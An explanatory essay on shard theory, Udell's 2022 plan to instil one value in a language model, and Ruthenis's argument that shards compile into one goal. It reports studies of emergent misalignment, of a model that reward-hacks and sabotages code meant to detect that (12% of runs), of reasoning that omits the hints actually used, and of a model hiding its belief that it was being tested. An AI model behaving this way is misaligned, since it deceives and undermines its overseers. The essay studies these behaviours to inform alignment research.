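# The shard theory alignment scheme and the argument that shards merge into one goal

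## What did Udell's shard theory plan propose?

Shard theory is an account of how learning systems, including human brains and artificial neural networks, acquire their values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it in 2022. They thought that a trained mind has many separate learned influences on its decisions, which they called shards, rather than a single goal that explains everything it does. Each shard is active in some situations and dormant in others. In August 2022 David Udell, a member of the small research group Team Shard, published a short plan for using the theory in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what the people responsible for them intend. He wanted to instil one chosen value in a language model and then have researchers work on the rest of the problem with the model's help. Thane Ruthenis, who thought shard theory was basically correct, argued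 that plans of this kind fail because a capable agent will merge its shards into a more unified goal and may discard the chosen value in the process.

### How a shard forms

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, the reward, that depends on how things went. A training algorithm then changes the program so that whatever it did just before a high reward becomes more likely in similar circumstances. Here the program is a neural network, and the algorithm makes small adjustments to a very large number of internal connection strengths. The developers decide when to give reward, but they cannot write a goal into the network. What it ends up pursuing depends on which of its internal computations the adjustments happened to strengthen.

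*Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024) retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. At first the baby gets juice by luck. When sugar reaches its tongue, the brain's reward circuitry fires, and a process called credit assignment strengthens the computations that ran shortly beforehand, including something like "if a juice pouch is within reach, grab it". That computation is then more likely to run the next time a pouch is within reach, and it grows stronger each time it leads to juice. Over time, credit assignment also strengthens earlier steps, such as moving around to find a pouch or working out where an unseen one might be. Working that out takes a world-model, the child's internal picture of its surroundings, which by now includes the concept "juice pouch". The strengthened computations attach to that concept and together make up a juice shard.

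An older child has many shards, which often favour incompatible actions. Pope and Turner use "bidding" as a metaphor for how these shards compete. An active juice shard raises the probability of plans that, according to the world-model, end in juice, and may lower the probability of plans that don't. Other shards favour other plans at the same time, and the child's actual plan results from their combined influence. According to the theory, social values grow in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The reward from the smile strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke.

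How well shard theory fits real brains is uncertain. The 2024 post comparing it with psychology and neuroscience finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, a well-studied kind of learning, but that it leaves out top-down influences that may make value-learning in the brain less local. In a wiki entry, Udell and a pseudonymous co-author, Noosphere89, give a more modest working definition for AI, in which shards are computations in a neural network that steer behaviour and switch on in particular contexts.

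### What reward schedules are supposed to do

Udell had set out the theory behind his plan in *Shard Theory*, an overview he posted on 11 August 2022. It discusses how an agent's values relate to its reward schedule, meaning which behaviour earns reward in training, in what situations and in what order. (Udell calls this a "reinforcement schedule", a pairing of states of the world with reinforcement events.) On this view, reward shapes the agent's values rather than specifying what they should be, so a researcher who understood the process could choose a schedule for the values it would produce.

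Udell expected early training to produce many values because credit assignment is crude. He thought the brain might plausibly follow a rule such as strengthening everything that ran in the last 30 seconds, minus whatever was running just before that. Such a rule also strengthens anything that tends to accompany reward. If a baby cries, a red lollipop comes closer and the baby gets it into his mouth, then the crying, the response to red discs and the reaching all gain strength. Random twitches during those 30 seconds gain some too, but since they don't reliably lead to sugar, they never become more than a tic. Udell concluded that getting an agent to adopt a particular value should not be hard, so long as acting on it brings in extra reward during training. Keeping other values out would be harder, and he expected any human values in such an agent to exist alongside a lot of "random alien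 nonsense shards".

As the agent becomes more capable, its larger shards become more sophisticated, and Udell modelled them as parties to a negotiation. He gave the example of a student who turns down the best law school that would admit her because she dislikes her own egotism and expects the school to make it worse. Her refusal is hard to explain if she has a fixed utility function, which gives every outcome a number and so settles all trade-offs consistently, because the money would help with most of her other aims. It is easier to explain if her values are shards, because law school would keep rewarding the egotistical shard, and her other shards steer her elsewhere while they still outweigh it.

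Udell saw a set of shards as a lossy compression of a utility function, not as an alternative to one. A complete ranking of possible worlds is far too big for a brain to hold, so in his view it holds a shard for each term of the function instead. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as if it were maximising a blend of them.

Udell also noted that shard theory does not explain well how people get better over a lifetime at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and with no new punishment. It is hard to see how simple reward circuitry could learn to do that. He thought the plan would probably not work, and argued for trying it mainly because few people had studied how reward schedules relate to values.

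### The plan and its two conjectures

The plan itself, Udell's *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* (2022), came out of SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, where Team Shard worked under John Wentworth. It is barely longer than a page. The steps, in order, are:

1. Master the theory of how values form in trained systems.
2. Build tools for examining those values in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer or action.
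3. Use the theory and the tools to instil a target value in a powerful language model. Udell's examples were corrigibility (willingness to accept correction, change or shutdown from the people responsible for the system), niceness and libertarianism.
4. Leave the remainder of the alignment problem to researchers who have that model to help them.

Udell added that this was easier said than done, and that mastering value formation and building the tools "contain almost all of the original alignment problem". In the post, Udell divides up the problem and bets on where to start, but does not solve it.

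Udell had in mind a theory that would explain, for any setting of the training variables, which algorithms form inside the network and how. He thought people could not succeed in aligning machine-learning systems without finding such a theory.

Team Shard began by conjecturing that reinforcement strengthens the computations that steer a system's behaviour into reinforcement events. It also conjectured that these computations form only around abstractions the system already represents when it is reinforced.

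Together, the conjectures imply that the order of training matters. If developers reward a model for true statements before it has any concept of honesty, no honesty shard can form. The reward will instead strengthen computations that use some concept the model does have, perhaps "what the tester already believes". The same reward might produce a quite different value if given after the model has learned what honesty is. Udell bet that there were many regularities in how training variables shape values, some of them quantitative, and that the way to find them was to fine-tune language models (train them further) under many different conditions.

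### Experiments in text adventures

The first experiments used text adventures, games in which the player reads a description of the surroundings and types commands. Team Shard used Microsoft's software for making such games, which *TextWorld* (2018) introduced. Researchers can write games by hand or generate them automatically. They control the generator's settings for both training and test games, so they can study how learned behaviour carries over from one to the other. The games are difficult for reinforcement learning because commands combine words in a vast number of ways and the descriptions leave out part of the game's state.

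When Udell wrote, the team was still trying to get reinforcement learning to work on GPT-J, an openly available language model. GPT-2, which is older and weaker, played too badly to train this way, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. It made up invalid actions, such as typing that it had succeeded in getting the gold out of the locked box.

Once the model could play competently, the researchers could vary the training and then test the model off-distribution, in situations unlike the ones it had trained on, to see what it pursued. Team Shard tested whether the agent valued something by checking whether it would give up something else to get it. Suppose that in every training game the gold is in a chest in the kitchen. In the test games, the gold, the chest and the kitchen are in three different places, so going to one means a detour from the others. If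 the model goes out of its way to reach an empty chest, it has learned to value chests at least a little.

Wentworth's programme was not committed to language models in particular, and a commenter asked why a plan based on shard theory should be. Udell replied in the comments on *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* that most other reinforcement-learning agents were too incompetent to study. Team Shard had looked at an OpenAI agent that could make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. In *Team Shard Status Report*, Udell (2022) reported that when the agent was given a full stack of diamonds at the start, it still punched trees and made basic tools, the usual first steps. This fits shard theory's prediction that an agent will value the steps as well as the result, but training had rewarded the steps directly, and the agent was clumsy enough that it may have been acting aimlessly. Very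 small agents in toy worlds are competent, but Udell did not expect the degenerate values they form to tell him much about large models. Agents that play CoinRun, a simple platform game, are also competent enough to study, but they give an observer less information than a language model, which can write down its intermediate reasoning.

His remaining reason concerned safety. A language model ordinarily learns from a fixed collection of text, so its outputs don't affect what it sees next. Udell tentatively expected such training to select less strongly for the sort of coherence that makes an agent dangerous, and he thought it quite plausible that developers would train the first human-level systems this way. This argument fits poorly with experiments in text adventures, where the model's commands determine what it reads next. It supports starting from a language model better than it supports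 the reinforcement learning that Team Shard meant to do afterwards.

### Guiding Externalized Monologues

Under the plan, researchers would observe a model's values mainly through its written reasoning. Udell called the technique Guiding Externalized Monologues, or GEM, and it was still in development in August 2022. Researchers would first tune a model to write out its thinking about each decision, then make sure that the decision causally depended on that legible monologue. The second requirement matters most because without it, a model could choose an action internally and then write a plausible explanation for it. If the requirement holds, changing the right part of the text would change the action.

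Udell wanted to use GEM to train models as well as to observe them. Ordinary reinforcement learning responds to what a model does, but a model can do the right thing for different reasons. If researchers can read those reasons, they can use them in training. He also thought GEM might be a safer way to make models more capable than "blindly RL tuning" them on a task, and that giving it to the leading AI companies might give alignment researchers a little more time.

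Commenters doubted that words could expose a model's values at all. Udell replied that he expected a lot of significant computation to stay hidden in the network, and that he intended to investigate it with other methods, which the post does not mention. One was causal tracing, in which researchers intervene on a network's internal activity piece by piece to find which parts an output depends on. The team had some practice with this method, and Udell had reported that a model fine-tuned on value-laden sentences seemed to store their content in the same place as ordinary facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands.

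He also hoped to leave less room for hidden thinking. A language model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps in each pass through its network, which produces the next bit of text. Longer reasoning has to go through the written scratchpad, unless the model can store it elsewhere. Udell proposed to keep the limit on steps tight and to check the text for steganography, messages concealed in innocent-looking writing. He argued that the less a model can do in a single pass, the less likely it is that a planner with its own aims will form within that pass and deceive the people watching.

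### Why one value, and why hand over the rest

People have many values, and Udell regarded instilling even one of them reliably as an "impossible" hurdle, so his plan targeted only one. He meant this as a stopgap. If a model with one good value can help researchers build models with better ones, they have to clear only one such hurdle at the start. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland described the plan a little differently in their survey of the field that month, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). In their version, Team Shard would instil human values, rather than a single value, and then use the partly aligned models to solve the full problem. Larsen found the approach promising. Lifland was not sure he agreed with shard theory's core claims but thought the proposed research useful.

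A commenter on *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* asked whether it was too early to call this combination of techniques *the* shard theory plan, before researchers had shown that the theory worked in small models. Udell replied that people do better research with a fairly detailed path to impact in mind, because without one it is easy to overlook a core problem. The commenter was inclined to agree that the separate ideas had promise, but pointed out that a plan that needs all of them to work is much less likely to succeed than any one of them. As a nearer goal, the commenter suggested predicting what behaviour and internal circuits an agent would have after training in a new toy environment. That would test the theory of value formation without relying on written reasoning or on a helpful model at the end.

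In *Shard Theory*, Udell argued that alignment comes in degrees, so an imperfect result could still be very valuable. If training gives an agent some shards for human values among many useless ones, he argued, the human-value shards will bargain on humanity's behalf as the agent gets smarter, and even a small share of what a very powerful agent achieves would be enormous. For this to work, those shards have to remain distinct parties to the bargain while the agent becomes far more intelligent than it was when they formed.

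## Can training shape a chosen value, and can written reasoning reveal it?

Udell's plan requires training to give the AI a shard that can bargain on humanity's behalf, and researchers need a way to check that it has. In a long, almost line-by-line comment on *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, John Wentworth, whose programme hosted Team Shard, doubted that the plan's tools could do either.

### Objections to the theory of value formation

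Wentworth agreed with more of Udell's diagnosis than his tone suggests. He was about 80% convinced that aligning machine-learning systems requires a mechanistic theory of how algorithms form during training. The alternative he could imagine was to train slowly and pause often to inspect the network, using very good interpretability tools to work out what its internals compute. But he expected building these tools to require much the same theoretical progress.

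Wentworth objected to the experiments. Team Shard planned to infer values from what a model did in text adventures, and he thought behaviour was too uninformative for that. A model that goes out of its way to reach an empty chest may represent chests as worth having, or it may just have a habit of heading for any chest the game mentions. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find out how the network represents chests. Wentworth would have started with toy models, because nobody knew what a value would look like in a full-sized language model or where to search for one.

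Udell answered that he had turned to language models because of his doubts about clumsy and very small agents. He granted that the work would be useless if researchers could learn nothing from modern language models about "genuine consequentialists", agents that choose actions for their outcomes. But both would be massive neural networks, and he thought it plausible that findings about one would carry over to the other.

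A reader of Udell's status report argued that finding rough proxies for reward in weak agents of any kind would hardly confirm shard theory, because machine-learning researchers already expected models that aren't very smart to follow such proxies. The reader suggested that if the theory is false, it will probably fail for smarter models, which may drop the proxies they learned early on and aim for something else.

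In September 2022, Thomas Kwa and Udell met for an hour to list everything that would have to go right for the plan to work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had told Udell that he would get interested once he saw that Udell understood the difficulties and had a plan for them. In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, Kwa (2022) considered a version that instils corrigibility in reinforcement-learning agents and then scales them up to superintelligence. Kwa's requirements included that the map from reward schedules to behaviour is not hopelessly complicated, and that researchers can work backwards from the behaviour they want to a schedule that produces it. Udell added that the relationships must hold across many training set-ups and not only in weak models, and that corrigibility must not be too hard to pinpoint.

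Kwa doubted that shard theory had made the problem easier. Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which is finding an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Shard theorists reject this division, but Kwa pointed out that two networks can behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards. Selecting on behaviour cannot distinguish them, with or without the division. He concluded that researchers would still need to see inside the model or give feedback on how it reached its decisions. A commenter objected that the older division works against how minds learn, while shard theory does not. Kwa then weakened his claim slightly, saying that the shard version was not clearly much easier.

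Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who posts as LawrenceC, discussed the same point in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022). His seventh thesis is that developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by varying the reward schedule. Chan agreed that some procedure for this exists in principle but expected it to be quite hard to find in practice. He cited small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. These networks solve the task using a handful of wave frequencies, which seem to vary with the random numbers each network starts from, even when the data and training procedure are the same. The example is suggestive, but networks with different frequencies can all add correctly, so a difference in mechanism need not mean a difference in values. Chan thought the question was mainly empirical and asked for experiments.

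Quintin Pope, a member of Team Shard, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he somewhat doubted there was any process for aligning an AI to an arbitrary goal. He preferred to copy, as far as possible, the process that gives people their values, because it might reproduce aspects of those values that nobody had thought to specify. He compared this to having a person copy a painting by hand instead of photographing it, since a photograph matches the colours more exactly but misses the texture of the brushstrokes. If Pope is right, Udell's third step is harder for some values than for others, so libertarianism and niceness are not equally available targets.

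### A network with two goals

One of Chan's suggestions was to look for shards inside small agents that other researchers had already trained. Turner's team did this with a maze-solving network that Langosco and colleagues had trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They had rewarded it for reaching cheese that was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, reported that each team member recorded predictions along the way to guard against hindsight bias.

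In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first asked whether the agent chose randomly between the cheese and the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reaches a square where the routes to the two divide. A simple statistical model using three distances in each maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. This is odd because the agent has to walk around walls, and it suggests that seeing the cheese nearby helps trigger cheese-seeking.

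The team then found 11 channels, out of 128 at a layer about halfway through the network, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. These edits only partly controlled the agent, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking circuits that the team did not find.

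This is good evidence that a trained network can contain something like shards, and it meets Wentworth's demand to look at the insides. But Mini and colleagues examined a finished network rather than trying to produce a chosen value. The original experiments come closer to that. Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear in training, and the agent was more likely to learn to go to the cheese when the region was larger. That is the kind of quantitative relationship Udell had bet on. In another maze, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they later offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it didn't distinguish between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape.

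### Narrow training with wide effects

Later experiments on language models gave more surprising results. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The broad misalignment did not appear in a control experiment where the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer-security class.

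So what the model learned from the code depended on what the code implied about its writer. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they reported that a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters controlled the effect most strongly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. This fits Team Shard's conjecture that reinforcement works on abstractions the model already has. But the theory did not lead anyone to predict the effect. Betley and colleagues found it by accident and remarked that a mature science of alignment would have predicted it.

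A model fine-tuned on one narrow dataset may be a poor stand-in for a commercial one. Monte MacDiarmid, who had worked on the maze study, led a more realistic experiment at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model information about reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the intended task, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also reasoned about harmful goals and became willing to cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

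Later, ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. This fits shard theory, since training had strengthened good behaviour in one kind of situation and barely changed it in another. The result is discouraging for a plan that relies on instilling a value and then having the model do research, because that research would also be agentic work.

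One of the most effective remedies was a very small change to the training prompt. When the prompt included a statement that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting, the model still hacked almost all the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff, Warncke and colleagues (2025) showed it in a simpler case in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later wrote in capitals but in English. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

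Inoculation is probably the closest method so far to what Udell wanted from reward schedules. The rewarded behaviour stays the same, but changing the situation in which the model earns the reward produces different values. Researchers can now do this on purpose and expect roughly the right outcome, but they are still far from being able to name a value such as corrigibility and write down the schedule that produces it. *Shard theory alignment requires magic*, a critique of shaping values through reward, describes the missing part as free parameters that shard theorists often overlook, and uses "magic" for any step that nobody yet knows how to do.

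Udell claims that alignment cannot succeed without a full theory of value formation. A commenter on *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* found such confidence in a negative claim hard to justify, and thought it extremely plausible that humanity would survive even if very little of the supposedly "necessary" work were used. A member of Team Shard partly agreed, because making an AI aligned enough that it doesn't want to kill everyone might turn out to be very easy. Inoculation prompting slightly supports the commenter's view, since developers can use it without the theory Udell had in mind, but this doesn't show that such methods will be enough for much more capable systems.

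### Do the words carry the values?

Wentworth was harsher about the second tool. He borrowed an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, that words only trace real thoughts. Wentworth argued that a language model does not represent its values in English, so training it to think aloud would produce a lot of English "kinda related to some values maybe". He added that people find it very hard to put much of their thinking into words, and that he could turn off his own inner monologue and sometimes thought faster without it.

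One commenter replied that even an incomplete running summary could be of some use in managing an AI. Wentworth did not think "some use" was a worthwhile goal unless the gains added up across methods and survived a change of architecture. He did accept the narrower point that having an inner monologue can't be much of a handicap, since many intelligent people have one. Udell took the worry seriously and proposed leaving the model so little room to compute silently that it had to do most of its thinking in writing.

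Models now routinely write long chains of thought, so researchers can measure how much the text leaves out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. More reinforcement learning on hard tasks raised these rates at first, but they levelled off well below half.

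Those hints were so easy to use that following one took hardly any thought. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), where the model had to do some working to get the answer. It almost always wrote that working down. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues give the general reason in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). On a hard enough task, a current model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, because it can do only a limited number of steps in one pass. They see this as an opportunity for safety, but a fragile one, because changes in training or architecture could remove it.

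Udell's reply therefore holds up for long calculations but is weaker for values. A preference, like an easy hint, can change a decision with very little computation, so the model need not write it down. The written reasoning will probably show how a model carries out a difficult plan more reliably than why it favoured that plan over another.

The same goes for some beliefs. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with a tool that turns a network's internal activity into readable sentences, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Its researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods. Such tools seem a natural supplement to GEM, since Udell always meant to examine the hidden computation as well, but they are not a proven way to predict behaviour in general. *Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026)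 tested whether AI agents could predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

GEM seems to have ended without results. At the time of Udell's status report, the team was about to start on the monologues, with "actual results" to follow, but searches turn up no published results under the name. Reading a model's reasoning did become common practice, but this happened because companies trained models to reason in order to make them more capable.

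This uneven record also supports the commenter's warning against combining several bets in one plan. The commenter preferred to keep them separate, so that each could succeed or fail on its own and the benefits might add up if several succeeded. Reading chains of thought has partly succeeded without a theory of value formation, and so has inoculation prompting without GEM.

### Handing over the rest

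Udell's last step depends on models being useful for alignment research, and they already do some of it. Anthropic tested AI agents on a benchmark where they must investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with Anthropic's activity-to-text tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned. Karvonen and colleagues took their experiments from an automated pipeline in which AI agents find unexpected behaviour in language models and edit prompts to explain it. This is substantial alignment research, but people chose the questions and built the tests, and a benchmark with a known answer is easier to score than an open problem.

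Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. There is a lot of work to do, and he wants the most competent help he can get, even if it is more competent than he is. Shah thinks the risks are also those of hiring, but more severe with AI. One is taking on someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. Udell hoped to reduce that risk by instilling a good value in the model before relying on its work. Developers have begun using AI for alignment research without a dependable way to instill such a value.

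## Why did Thane Ruthenis expect shards to be compiled into one goal?

Thane Ruthenis argued that even if developers could reliably instil a chosen value, it might not last, because a capable agent will study its own shards, work out what they seem to be for, and pursue that instead. He called this value compilation and described it in his 2022 post *Value Formation*.

In an earlier sketch, Ruthenis started from human behavior. Someone can change how they live after hearing a philosophical argument, and a person trapped in a dystopia could fake whatever values the regime demanded. Ruthenis thought shards alone could not explain this, because long-established shards change slowly. He concluded that some part of the mind must be able to reason out a new policy and put it into practice.

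### From shards to a planner

*Value Formation* begins with an agent that has shards, which Ruthenis mostly calls heuristics, but cannot yet plan. When shards conflict, their activation strengths help determine which prevails. Together the shards reliably earn a fair share of the available reward, say half. The environment is too complex for fixed responses to do much better, so training also builds a planner, which Ruthenis calls General-Purpose Search (GPS). The planner takes a problem, stated as features of the world and target values for them, and looks for actions that the world-model predicts would bring the features as close to those targets as possible.

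Ruthenis thought that training would give the planner one permanent problem, getting as much reward as possible, only under unnatural conditions. The agent may have no concept of the thing that earns reward, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Even if it does, its shards contain know-how that is missing from the world-model. A planner that bypassed the shards would lose this know-how and make the agent perform worse, and training favours only changes that improve performance a little straight away. Building a representation of the reward might also take many small steps, during which the planner would contribute nothing. So the planner starts out serving the shards, helping the agent get better at what it was already doing.

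To serve the shards well, the planner has to find out what they are for. Training has not made them easy to read, so the planner observes when each one activates and imagines situations to see how they respond. In a reply to a commenter, Ruthenis gave the example of someone camping in a forest who hears crunching sounds at night and is suddenly alert without knowing why. The camper can think it over, turn the reaction into a rule about such sounds, and then infer the goal of not being ambushed. Knowing the goal is more useful than having the reaction, because it also gives the camper reason to watch for movement in the grass and to avoid camping beside a noisy waterfall.

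Ruthenis called this a contextual goal. The planner can then treat contextual goals as clues to a broader goal. For example, avoiding ambushes, escaping from fights and living where prey is plentiful might all be ways to avoid death.

### How two goals become one

Conjunction is one of two ways the planner combines contextual goals. It finds a common purpose behind them and pursues that directly. Suppose one shard keeps a quantity x at 5 and another keeps y at 3. A third quantity in the world, r, equals x + y, so it stays at 8. The planner infers that both shards probably existed to hold r at 8. It adopts "keep r at 8" as a goal, about as strong as the two old goals combined, and stops pursuing x and y for their own sake.

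After compilation, the agent may behave exactly as before in familiar surroundings. But if it moves to a place where r = x + 2y, its behaviour can change. With its original shards, it would still keep x at 5 and y at 3, and r would rise to 11. The compiled agent wants r at 8, and one way to get that is to leave y at 3 and lower x to 2. Trainers who cared about x would then lose it, with no warning from the agent's earlier behaviour.

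The planner might instead have settled on x − y if something in the world depended on the difference, since in the agent's experience x − y stayed at 2 just as reliably as x + y stayed at 8. Ruthenis acknowledged that several final sets of values can fit the same initial shards. He thought this was probably fine for people, but that even an AI with well-chosen shards might kill everyone in some outcomes.

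Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who grew up rich and loved expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, the man concludes that he really values high status. He still likes the cars and pillows, but he would happily exchange them for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. Ruthenis feared that an AI with a shard for valuing humans might likewise decide that it likes humanity only as an instance of something more abstract. That could be something nice, such as all possible sapient life, or something for which humans are a poor substitute.

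When the planner finds no common purpose, it keeps both goals and weighs them against each other, which Ruthenis called disjunction. His example is a person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma. If the goals conflict, the planner can use the activation strengths of the underlying shards to set the trade-off. It can also take a compiled goal apart and try again. For example, someone whose smoking conflicts with their health might realise that they smoke to relax and to feel cool, and carry a stylish fidget toy instead.

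All of this happens in the agent's own thinking. Training gave it the planner and the shards, but the developers' rewards need not influence which broader goals it derives from them.

### What "one goal" can mean

An agent might have one goal in the sense that it trades off many values consistently. It might have fewer and broader values than it started with. Or it might care about a single thing.

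Consistent trade-offs don't in themselves threaten a target value, because human welfare could be one of many terms in the utility function. Like Udell, Quintin Pope pictured a consistent agent as balancing many values. In a comment on nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), he contrasted this with a collapse into some narrow idea of what people "really" want.

Ruthenis said compilation might produce something fully unified, like a perfect hedonist's desire for pleasure, or might leave a shorter list of values that don't fit together perfectly. When a commenter asked what would happen to a network with a diamond shard and an ice-cream shard, he replied that the two can't merge, and that the agent would work out what trade-offs it was willing to make between them.

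His case against shard-based plans therefore depends on the agent's values becoming fewer and broader, as happens when the vain man gives up his cars. The diamond example shows that a value can stay separate if the planner finds nothing broader for it to serve, so a target value might survive. Ruthenis gives no way to predict which values will merge.

Ruthenis also wrote that "at the limit of optimality, everything wants to be a wrapper-mind". The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist used "wrapper-mind" to mean an agent whose whole intelligence serves a goal that nothing it learns can revise. A child who loves spaceships may grow up to love engineering and later theoretical physics, but a wrapper-mind would apply an adult's abilities, and eventually far greater ones, to the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. Nostalgebraist thought such minds would be disastrous for anyone who did not share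 their goal exactly, but saw no reason to think they were inevitable, since humans are not wrapper-minds.

A wrapper-mind is an agent with a fixed goal, which may be complicated. An agent that is still compiling its values revises its goals in response to what it learns, so it becomes a wrapper-mind only if it stops revising them. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, listed the standard reasons to expect that outcome, including that consistent decision-making seems to imply it. When Alex Turner asked why it would, Nesov replied that he had cited the reasons to separate two issues and did not necessarily accept them.

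### Would inconsistency ruin an agent?

Ruthenis's first reason for expecting compilation was that an agent pulled toward different goals from moment to moment works against its own past and future plans, and others can exploit it. Suppose it prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice and tea to coffee. It starts with tea, pays a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to get the tea back. It ends up with tea again and is three pence poorer. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

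Many writers on AI safety have cited "coherence theorems" here, which supposedly prove that an agent must act as if maximising expected utility (the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) or risk choosing strategies that are worse than others open to it. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that no such theorem exists. Some theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will act as if maximising expected utility, but they don't show that an agent will do worse if it violates the axioms, which takes a separate argument for each axiom.

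In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examined those arguments. The tea drinker violates transitivity, the axiom that rules out circular preferences, and a money pump can exploit that violation. But nobody has produced a money pump for continuity, the axiom that an agent should accept some risk of a bad outcome if the chance of a better one is high enough. An agent with an absolute rule against risking human lives would violate continuity. It might pay a penny to avoid an ever smaller risk, which may look foolish, but it would not be sure to lose. Bales and Thornley disagree about completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Thornley argues that no money pump can establish it for advanced AI, while Bales suspects that one can. Completeness matters for shards because an agent whose shards favour different options may have no settled preference between them.

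Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments give some reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. That seems reasonable as a tendency, since an agent that keeps losing pennies has a motive to sort out its preferences. But it could do so by settling how much tea it would give up for coffee, without discovering a deeper value behind both. As Bales points out, saying that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility doesn't describe what is going on inside it.

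A commenter on *Value Formation* made a similar objection, arguing that utility is a context-dependent measure for trading diamonds against ice cream, and that the agent need not maximise it everywhere. Ruthenis conceded that a shard for ice cream might be satisfied with a thousand ice creams, but he thought the agent might then maximise its chance of getting them, or how long it kept them. He also expected a very capable agent to find extremely good plans with trivial effort, so even an agent looking for a plan that was good enough might come close to maximising in practice.

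### Speed and unfamiliar surroundings

Ruthenis also argued that a large collection of contextual goals is slow to use. If the planner has to check every goal and resolve every conflict before acting, the agent might be attacked first. He later granted that shards that act without consulting the planner may be faster and better adapted to their usual environment than an agent with one explicit goal. He came to expect that shards would handle most immediate decisions and a unified goal would govern long-term planning. The need for speed is a reason to keep old shards as skills, but by itself it gives the agent little reason to replace the values behind them.

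His argument from unfamiliar surroundings is better. A person who knows only the customs of a small society may be lost in an alien one, but if they have concluded that the customs were there to make people happy, they can find out what makes the aliens happy. The commenter replied that people's caring is mostly not made up of such customs, and that someone may already have a shard for making people happy, which should carry over to new places without any merger. This seems right for values that are broad to begin with, but an agent whose shards attach to narrower things would still gain from working out what those shards were for.

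### Does training select for one goal?

In the same exchange, Ruthenis said he now thought training would instil the tendency to compile shards into one goal, because an agent that works out what training shaped it to do, and does that, will score better in new situations. He no longer thought that a collection of shards would want to compile itself.

In December 2022 he went further, arguing that if the training environments are varied enough, any set of shards will eventually fail in one of them, and only an agent that explicitly pursues whatever training rewards will do well in all of them. Any other goal would sometimes distract the agent or waste scarce resources, so training would tend to remove it.

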